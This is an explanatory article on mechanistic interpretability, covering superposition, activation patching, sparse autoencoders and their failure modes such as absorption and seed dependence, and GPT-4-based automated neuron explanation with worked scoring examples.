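# Sparse Autoencoders and Automated Interpretability: Finding, Naming and Connecting the Parts of a Transformer

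## What is inside a transformer, and what would it mean to understand it?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers design the training process, but training sets the model's billions of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those weights compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as finer control.

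A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal numbers into units that are each meant to stand for one thing. Automated interpretability uses a second language model to describe such units in ordinary words and then tests the descriptions. Researchers apply both techniques mainly to the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. We will treat each of the five words as one token for simplicity. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. From then on, each of the five positions has its own vector, called the residual stream, which the layers update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes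 the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. The vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention layers and MLP layers alternate. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. At the last position, "in", the stream starts with the embedding of a preposition, which doesn't help predict a city. A head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, extracts a vector from each, and adds a transformed version of the weighted sum to the stream at "in". If most of the weight is on "Tower", the head moves what the model has computed about the tower to "in", where the model makes its prediction.

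An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give an equation that splits into two steps:

a = σ(W_in · γ(h) + b_in)

h_new = h + W_out · a + b_out

Here h is the residual stream at one position, the W's and b's are weights, and γ rescales the stream. The function σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry of a is the activation of one MLP neuron. A neuron's row in W_in determines which pattern in the stream makes it fire, and its column in W_out is the vector it adds to the stream when it fires. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. So halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and everything they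 pass on has to go through the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at "in" by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one. If "Paris" has a logit of 8 and "Rome" a logit of 5, "Paris" is e³, or about 20, times as probable. These figures are invented, as are all the activations and logits below.

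This whole route still doesn't show where the model gets the fact. In a well-known 2022 paper, Meng and colleagues proposed that the model recalls it in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject, here "Tower". We need a few more terms to state such a claim precisely and check it.

### Activations, features and circuits

An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that some part of the model computes for one token of one input. The model computes new activations for every token, using the same weights for every prompt.

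A feature is a property of the input, or of the coming output, that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or the next word probably being a city. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three working definitions. The first, any function of the input, allows arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, properties that people understand, would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had learned but no chemist had discovered. They settled on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular. Gurnee and colleagues used the second definition, counting only properties that most people would recognise.

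Most work in the area also assumes that features are directions. Each feature has a fixed vector, and an activation is the sum of those vectors, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

A circuit is a small set of units, and the connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example that is much tidier than real circuits, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer fires on the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace", and its output raises the logit of "Prize".

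### Three features in two dimensions

Neurons seem like the natural units to study. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect training to align features with neurons. There is no such reason to expect features to align with the coordinates of the residual stream, because it could be rotated, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, without changing the model's behavior.

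But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic neuron would respond to only one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher learns little from seeing such a neuron fire.

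The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation: a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest interesting case fits on paper. Store three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions, as arrows of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

We read a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow, then applying ReLU. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is cos 120°, or −0.5.

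| Features present | Dot products (A, B, C) | After ReLU (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.5 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the read-out is perfect, because the overlap produces only negative numbers and ReLU sets them to zero. With two at full strength, each is read out at half its true value. With A at full strength and B at half, B is read out as zero, and the read-out is the same as for A alone at 0.75. All three at full strength cancel out. This distortion is called interference. Neither coordinate corresponds to a single feature. The horizontal one, for example, is positive for A and negative for B and C.

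The arrangement is useful only when features are rarely active at the same time. If each of the three is active on 1 percent of tokens, independently of the others, about 1 percent of the tokens with at least one active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of tokens, that share is 57 percent.

Elhage and colleagues observed this behavior in small networks trained to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network stored no more than two features, because a purely linear network gains nothing by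 storing more features than it has dimensions. High-dimensional spaces have far more room than a plane, since the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

It is less clear how far this applies to real models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Gurnee and colleagues studied models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found many early-layer neurons that fire on large collections of unrelated phrases. Sparse combinations of these neurons represented features like the compound "social security". In the middle layers, a property such as "this is Python code" seemed to have its own neuron. So superposition probably occurs in real language models, more in some layers than others, though researchers dispute whether it makes neurons polysemantic.

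### Testing what a unit does

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that fires on every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and the model answers "Paris" on those prompts. The neuron may still have nothing to do with the answer, because the word "Eiffel" could trigger both separately. The researcher can test this with an intervention, which means setting the neuron's value by hand while keeping the prompt, the weights and every earlier computation the same. Any change in the output must then result from the change to the neuron.

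A common yardstick is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", or 8 − 5 = 3.

Ablation replaces the activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. If zeroing the neuron lowers the logit difference to 1.8, its effect is 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying models that score text by human preference, classes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. Later layers may receive values that never occur in normal use, and some of the damage may come from this unusual input.

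Activation patching replaces the activation with the one from a different prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs. Run the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. Run a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output. Then run the corrupted prompt again with one activation restored from the clean run. If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 2 after the patch, the patch has recovered

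(2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.8

of the behaviour. The two prompts share their language, their grammar and the fact that they ask for a location, so the patch picks out what distinguishes one landmark from the other. An Italian version of the same sentence as the corrupted prompt would pick out the parts that track language.

The direction of the patch matters too. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, with both words corrupted, noising one part at a time finds the embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" corrupted. Redundancy, however, can make noising understate a unit's importance, because some models contain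 backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup replaced about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so a head that contributed 1.0 to a logit would appear to contribute 0.3.

The choice of corruption can also change the conclusion, as with the proposal about factual recall. Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject by adding random noise to its embedding. When Zhang and Nanda did the same in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the effect of patching the MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a different one instead, the peak no longer stood out. They suspect that the noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters, but they don't call the earlier result an illusion. An intervention therefore supports a causal claim only about the particular prompts and replacement used.

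Testing units one at a time is also slow. GPT-2 XL has about 307,000 MLP neurons, and each would need its own run. Attribution instead estimates the effects using a single backward pass through the network. This pass computes a gradient for every unit, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the unit's activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the size of the change in activation gives the estimated effect. For a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5, the estimated effect of setting it to zero is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, whereas ablation measured 1.2. The estimate is inexact because it uses a linear approximation around the current activation, and the network is nonlinear. Attribution is therefore better suited to drawing up a shortlist of units, which ablation or patching can then check.

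### Choosing, describing and connecting units

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network into components, describing the components, and validating the descriptions. They include interactions between components in the description. Here it helps to treat interactions separately, because a tool can describe components well without showing how they interact. That gives three tasks, each of which needs its own checks: choosing the components, describing what each one does, and finding how they connect.

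A sparse autoencoder chooses units by learning to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. These entries, called latents, are the proposed units. Latents are numbered directions without names, so a language model called an explainer writes a description of each one, usually from passages on which the latent fires. An explainer can also describe a neuron or any other direction, and it will produce a description whether or not the unit was a sensible choice.

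Neither tool shows how the parts are connected. Suppose the head and the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit had perfect labels, "copies the previous token" for the head and "fires on *Nobel Peace*" for the neuron. These labels would not establish that the neuron depends on this head, because it could get "Nobel" from another one. To find out, a researcher has to intervene on the connection itself, for example by path patching, which changes what this head delivers to this neuron without changing the head's effect on the rest of the model.

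## How does a sparse autoencoder split activations into readable units?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one hidden layer. To train one, researchers run a language model over a large body of text and save its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. The autoencoder learns to reproduce each saved vector. Its hidden layer usually has many times more units, called latents, than the vector has entries, but a sparsity rule lets only a few of them be active at once. Training uses no labels and leaves the language model unchanged, so what the latents represent comes from regularities in the activations.

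### Encoder, decoder and loss

In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, an encoder turns the activation vector x into a list of latent activations f, and a decoder turns f into a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_e · (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d · f + b_d

If x has n entries and the dictionary has m latents, W_e has m rows and W_d has m columns, each n numbers long. Row i of W_e determines which pattern makes latent i fire. Column i of W_d is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction, and these columns together form the dictionary. Both biases are learned. The encoder subtracts the same vector b_d from every input and the decoder adds it back, while b_e shifts the threshold at which each latent starts to fire.

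Training minimises the average, over all saved vectors, of the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the latents' activations. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues also fix the length of every decoder column at 1. Without that constraint, training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate, with no gain in sparsity. Papers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

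Stronger algorithms for learning dictionaries exist, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder partly because it scales to billions of vectors and partly because it resembles an MLP layer. The resemblance matters because a more powerful algorithm might find structure in the activations that the model's own layers could never extract.

### A dictionary of three latents

The three arrows from the superposition example can serve as a dictionary. Let the decoder columns be A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), let the encoder rows be the same vectors, and set the biases to zero.

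The encoder is then the same read-out as in that example, so the autoencoder reconstructs a feature exactly when that feature is active alone. If only A is present, at size 2, then f = (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns 2A = (2, 0).

When A and B are both present at size 2, x = 2A + 2B = (1, 1.73), which has length 2. Interference again halves both values, so f = (1, 1, 0). The reconstruction is A + B = (0.5, 0.87), which points in the same direction as x but has length 1 instead of 2.

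The decoder would have rebuilt x exactly from the code (2, 2, 0), but the encoder doesn't produce that code because it computes each latent from a single dot product, without accounting for what the other latents already explain. Doubling the encoder rows would correct the values for A and B together, but A alone would then come out as 4. Tilting A's row to (1, 0.58), at right angles to B, gives the correct value for A both alone and alongside B. It also gives zero for A whenever A and C occur together, so the tilt is worthwhile only if they rarely do. Bricken and colleagues found such tilts in their trained autoencoders, where latents with similar decoder columns had encoder rows that pointed further apart, so they let the encoder and decoder matrices differ.

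A one-step encoder is reliable only when few overlapping features are active together. The overlaps are much smaller in hundreds of dimensions, but dozens of latents may be active on each token, and their errors add up.

### Three ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence. Suppose a single feature of size 2 is present and its latent points in exactly the right direction. If f is the latent's activation and λ is the weight of the penalty, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the latent settles at 1.8 instead of 2. Researchers call this bias "shrinkage", and it has led them to try other ways of enforcing sparsity.

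The table shows four settings applied to the same encoder values, taken before any cut-off. The first two values come from features that are present, and 0.3 is interference.

| Rule | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| ReLU with the bias lowered by 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

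ReLU lets the interference through, and lowering the bias removes it at the price of understating both real features.

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK autoencoders on reconstruction error alone, without the L1 penalty that causes shrinkage. The researcher sets the sparsity directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. But every token gets exactly k latents, however simple or complicated it is. In the table, k = 2 would have been right, but the next token might need one latent or ten. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some can use more latents than others.

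JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. Values below θ become zero and values above it pass unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combined it with a penalty on the number of active latents, regardless of their size. A tiny change in θ usually changes no latent's output and so produces no gradient, so they estimate the gradient from values in a narrow window around the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

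Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave the best balance of sparsity and reconstruction overall. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU as good as TopK or slightly better on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each team favoured its own rule, and the gap between the two is small. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) argue that reconstruction can't rank such rules. They cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4 percent at k = 20 and 23.4 percent at k = 50. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so a badly chosen k would be harder to spot there.

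### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues began with a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, about the smallest model that has an MLP layer. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98 percent of those on which it fires strongly. The neuron that tracks this latent best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so a researcher looking only at neurons would have missed it. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, which is evidence that the model uses the latent's direction.

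At about the same time, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that the method also works on the residual stream of models with several layers. They used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions, with dictionaries from half to eight times that size. A training run took under an hour on one graphics processor. In one test, they edited latents to change which name the model predicted at the end of a sentence about two people and a gift. This took fewer edits than with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most.

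It was unclear whether these results would carry over to commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted interpretable latents from one such model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million were alive. The rest were dead, meaning that they never fired over 10 million tokens of text, so they took up computation and contributed nothing.

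Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, using 40 billion tokens, and reduced the share of dead latents to 7 percent. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Reconstruction error fell along a smooth power law as the dictionaries grew, but larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Gao and colleagues concede that many of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic.

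Few outsiders could afford to repeat such runs, but several developers have released their dictionaries. OpenAI published a set for GPT-2 small alongside its GPT-4 work. Google released Gemma Scope (2024) for Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope 2 (2025) for Gemma 3. Llama Scope (2024) covers Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen Scope (2026) covers Alibaba's Qwen models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested dictionaries from all of these suites and found that results varied widely.

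### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a vector at one place in the model. Trained on the output of an MLP layer, it can show which directions the layer wrote but not how the layer computed them from its input. A transcoder takes on that second job. It has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity rule, but it receives the MLP layer's input x and has to predict the layer's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + sparsity penalty

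Each latent in a transcoder has an encoder row that reads the layer's input and a decoder column that writes part of the layer's output. A researcher can replace the layer with the transcoder and trace a path from one latent to the next without passing through thousands of polysemantic neurons.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent has a separate decoder column for the MLP output of the layer where it reads the stream and of every later layer. The predicted output of layer 8 is therefore the sum of the contributions from the latents of layers 1 to 8. If a model strengthens the same feature over several consecutive layers, one cross-layer latent can cover them all, whereas a set of ordinary transcoders needs a latent in each. The extra columns make the transcoder larger, since a first-layer latent in a 50-layer model needs 50 of them. Attribution graphs, which a later section covers, often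 use latents of this kind.

A transcoder can match a layer's output while computing it differently, so low error doesn't show that the latents follow the same steps as the neurons they replace.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

No dictionary reconstructs activations perfectly. To measure how much the error matters, researchers replace the real activations with their reconstruction and run the rest of the language model. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40.

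How large the damage looks depends on how it is measured. Bricken and colleagues reported that their 4,096 latents recovered 79 percent of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction, and that a dictionary of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5 percent, compared with a model whose MLP activations are all zero. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well against it. Their GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2 percent by that measure. However, they also found that GPT-4's loss with the reconstruction in place was one that a language model could reach with 10 percent of GPT-4's training compute. The compute figure gives a much better sense of what the reconstruction is missing.

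One fix is to train the autoencoder to preserve the model's final predictions instead of the activation vector, so that it uses its latents for what affects behaviour. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead makes a small change to the language model's weights so that the model works with the inserted autoencoder. That may lower the loss, but the researcher is then studying a slightly different model.

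For experiments on single latents there is a simpler remedy, which Lamsiyah and colleagues write as

x′ = x + W_d · (f′ − f)

Here f′ is the edited list of latent activations. The experimenter keeps the original vector and adds only the difference that the edit makes to the reconstruction, so the part that the dictionary failed to explain is unchanged. Replacing the vector with the edited reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of reconstruction error.

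### Splitting and absorption

Training a larger dictionary on the same activations often replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) among 512, three among 4,096, and many more among 16,384. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. This splitting makes it hard to say how many features a model has, because the count changes with dictionary size. Otherwise it does little harm, because the narrower latents are usually easy to recognise and a small dictionary can serve as a summary of a large one.

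Absorption is more troublesome. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track a token's first letter. In a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they found one that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most such tokens but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A separate latent for "short" fired instead. This latent's decoder column had only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount. Ablating it made the model much worse at naming the first letter, but had no significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" component from it.

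This arrangement lowers the loss. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions P and Q, each of length 1 and at right angles, so that the token "short" has the vector P + Q. Two clean latents would each fire at 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. If the "short" latent points along P + Q instead, it can rebuild the vector alone by firing at √2, while the "starts with S" latent stays at 0. The reconstruction is identical, but the penalty falls to about 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, the merged latent never adds the first-letter direction by mistake.

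Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one occurred only in the presence of another, that pair showed absorption but the other two didn't. They then found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. A latent that seems to detect deception could have similar gaps, which wouldn't be visible in examples of it firing.

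The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues lists designs that build hierarchy into the dictionary. Some train nested dictionaries, in which a small group of latents must give a usable reconstruction before larger groups add detail. Others let a specific latent fire only if its general parent does. Both try to remove the condition under which absorption lowers the training loss, which seems more promising than tuning λ or k.

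### Different seeds, different dictionaries

The random seed that sets an autoencoder's initial weights affects which latents it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30 percent of the latents were shared across seeds. This dependence on the seed appeared in three language models and several types of autoencoder. It was stronger for TopK autoencoders than for ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

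An earlier finding was more hopeful. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different seed and found a close counterpart of their Arabic latent in its dictionary, with a correlation of 0.91. But they had picked that latent because it was easy to analyse. Paulo and Belrose looked at the whole dictionary, and they conclude that it is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model represents.

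*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the result less alarming. The paper estimates the probability that a latent similar to a given one will reappear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But the unstable latents weren't just noise, because together they covered roughly the same low-dimensional regions in every run, although each run divided those regions differently. A researcher who can do several runs can use the stability estimate to filter latents, and can treat a group of unstable latents as a single unit.

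### Massive activations

Most large language models produce a few extremely large values, in a handful of dimensions and mainly at certain tokens. These massive activations help attention heads put their weight on a token when there is no useful information to move. According to Delisle and Tan, these activations also distort the two metrics researchers usually use to judge a dictionary.

The first principal component, or PC1, is the single direction along which the activations vary most. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, it accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance. If PC1 accounts for 99.9 percent and a dictionary rebuilds it perfectly, the dictionary could miss a third of the remaining variance and still leave only about 0.03 percent of the total unexplained. In such a case, the reported error understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), where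 w is PC1's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside PC1.

Researchers measure a latent's importance by ablating it and recording how much worse the model predicts. In five of the models, an average of at least 43 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run. Among 50 latents chosen at random, 19 to 27 would have had no match.

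The cause is how TopK reconstructs PC1. It can use one latent that points along PC1, or it can do equally well with several that point partly along PC1 and partly off to the side, provided their sideways parts cancel. Each seed learns a different set. Ablating one latent in such a set leaves the sideways parts of the others uncancelled, which damages the model and makes that latent look important. In the four models where Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of such latents, this reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage.

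This result can be consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the stable latents matter most, because the latents that rebuild PC1 make up only about 1 percent of a dictionary. Across the whole dictionary, importance and stability had a weak positive correlation in every model. The problem is confined to the top-ranked latents, which researchers examine first.

Penalising the size of activations helps because latents that point partly sideways must activate more strongly to have the same effect. Adding an L1 term to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Comparisons of reconstruction error had therefore missed this advantage of the L1 penalty. Delisle and Tan's main repair is to subtract PC1 before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this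 raised the recurring share of the top 50 from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Error outside PC1 also fell, by a third in Qwen 2.5 7B but by less than 5 percent in the other models. For an existing dictionary, excluding latents that align with PC1 from the ranking works about as well and needs no retraining.

The gap between the error outside PC1 and the reported error varies across the released suites. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside PC1 was 2 to 5 percent larger than the reported error, partly because OpenAI rescales each activation before encoding it. In Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice as large, and in Qwen Scope it was 99 times as large. But Qwen Scope's developers had removed extreme activations before training, and applying a similar filter nearly eliminated the gap.

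Removing the first principal component (PC1) doesn't eliminate seed dependence across the whole dictionary. With or without PC1 removed, only 44 to 68 percent of latents recurred between runs with different random seeds.

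## How does a language model explain a neuron or a latent, and how is the explanation scored?

A person can label a neuron or a latent by reading passages on which it fires, but large models have too many neurons to label by hand. GPT-2 XL alone has 307,200. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, May 2023) used GPT-4 to write the descriptions and proposed a way to score each one automatically. Later methods mostly keep this procedure and change one or two of its steps.

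### Explain, simulate, score

The subject model is the one being studied, here GPT-2 XL. The explainer model writes a description of one of the subject's neurons, and the simulator model uses that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator.

Bills and colleagues first collected text on which each neuron fires. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bills's team took 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data, ran them through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they then chose the five excerpts containing its highest activations.

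The explainer, GPT-4, received these excerpts as a list, one token per line, with the neuron's activation beside each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt also included a few worked examples for other neurons. GPT-4 replied with a short phrase describing what the neuron seemed to respond to.

The simulator then received the phrase and a new excerpt without its activations. For each token, it assigned a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10. The predicted activation was the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the simulator gave 8 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the prediction was 6.8.

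The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations t and the simulated ones s:

r = Σ(t − t̄)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(t − t̄)² · Σ(s − s̄)² )

Here t̄ and s̄ are the averages of t and s over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions have a perfect positive linear relationship with the true activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to "deadlines and times of day", and the new excerpt has six tokens:

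| | My | essay | deadline | is | Friday | noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The true activations average 1.67 and the simulated ones 2.5. The products of the deviations sum to 55, and the squared deviations sum to 51.3 and 87.5, so

r = 55 / √(51.3 × 87.5) ≈ 0.82

The simulator put the peak at 10 instead of 8, missed the weak response to "Friday" and predicted a response to "noon" that never came. The score is still high because the largest activation dominates the correlation, and the simulator put its own largest prediction on the right token. Changing one part of the prediction at a time shows how much each error matters:

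| Simulated activations | Score |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 5 (as above) | 0.82 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 2, 5 ("Friday" corrected) | 0.86 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 ("noon" corrected) | 0.97 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 (right everywhere except "deadline") | 0.05 |

A simulator that is exactly right on five of the six tokens scores close to zero if it misses the peak activation. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, because doubling every simulated value leaves the correlation unchanged.

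### Which texts to score on

A description's score also depends on which excerpts are used. The random-only score uses excerpts drawn at random from the corpus, so it measures how well the description predicts the neuron on ordinary text. But *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) notes that most neurons fire rarely. A small random sample may therefore contain no activations to predict. If a neuron fires on each token independently with probability 1 in 10,000, it has about a 94 percent chance of staying silent through ten 64-token excerpts. When it stays silent, the correlation is undefined because the true activations don't vary.

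The top-and-random score uses both random excerpts and the excerpts on which the neuron fires most strongly. The strong excerpts guarantee some activity to predict, while the random ones lower the score of a description so broad that the simulator predicts activity everywhere.

Explanations of polysemantic neurons score higher on this mixture. If a neuron fires most strongly on legal citations and more weakly on recipes and football scores, the explanation "legal citations" may get a good top-and-random score while missing most of what the neuron does. Bills and colleagues reported this score partly to learn how well the method would work if someone solved polysemanticity.

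Neither score takes account of whether the errors affect the subject's output. For that, Bills and colleagues defined an ablation score, which in simplified notation is

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average change in the subject's next-token probabilities when the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's true activations. D(mean) is the change when the neuron's average activation replaces them. Both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the simulated activations shift the output by 0.004 and the average shifts it by 0.010, the score is 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6. A score of zero means the description is no more useful than knowing the neuron's average activation.

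Ablation scores take a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, because GPT-4 might have been writing phrases that helped the simulator but meant little to a human reader.

### The results for GPT-2 XL

Most of the descriptions were poor. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of 0.15. Scores were lower in deeper layers. OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, about a third of a percent of the total, and described most of these neurons as not very interesting.

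According to Atkinson and Feucht, roughly 98.5 percent of the neurons scored below 0.718. The score is a correlation, and its square is the share of variance that a linear fit explains, so only about 1.5 percent of the descriptions accounted for half or more of the variation in their neuron's activations.

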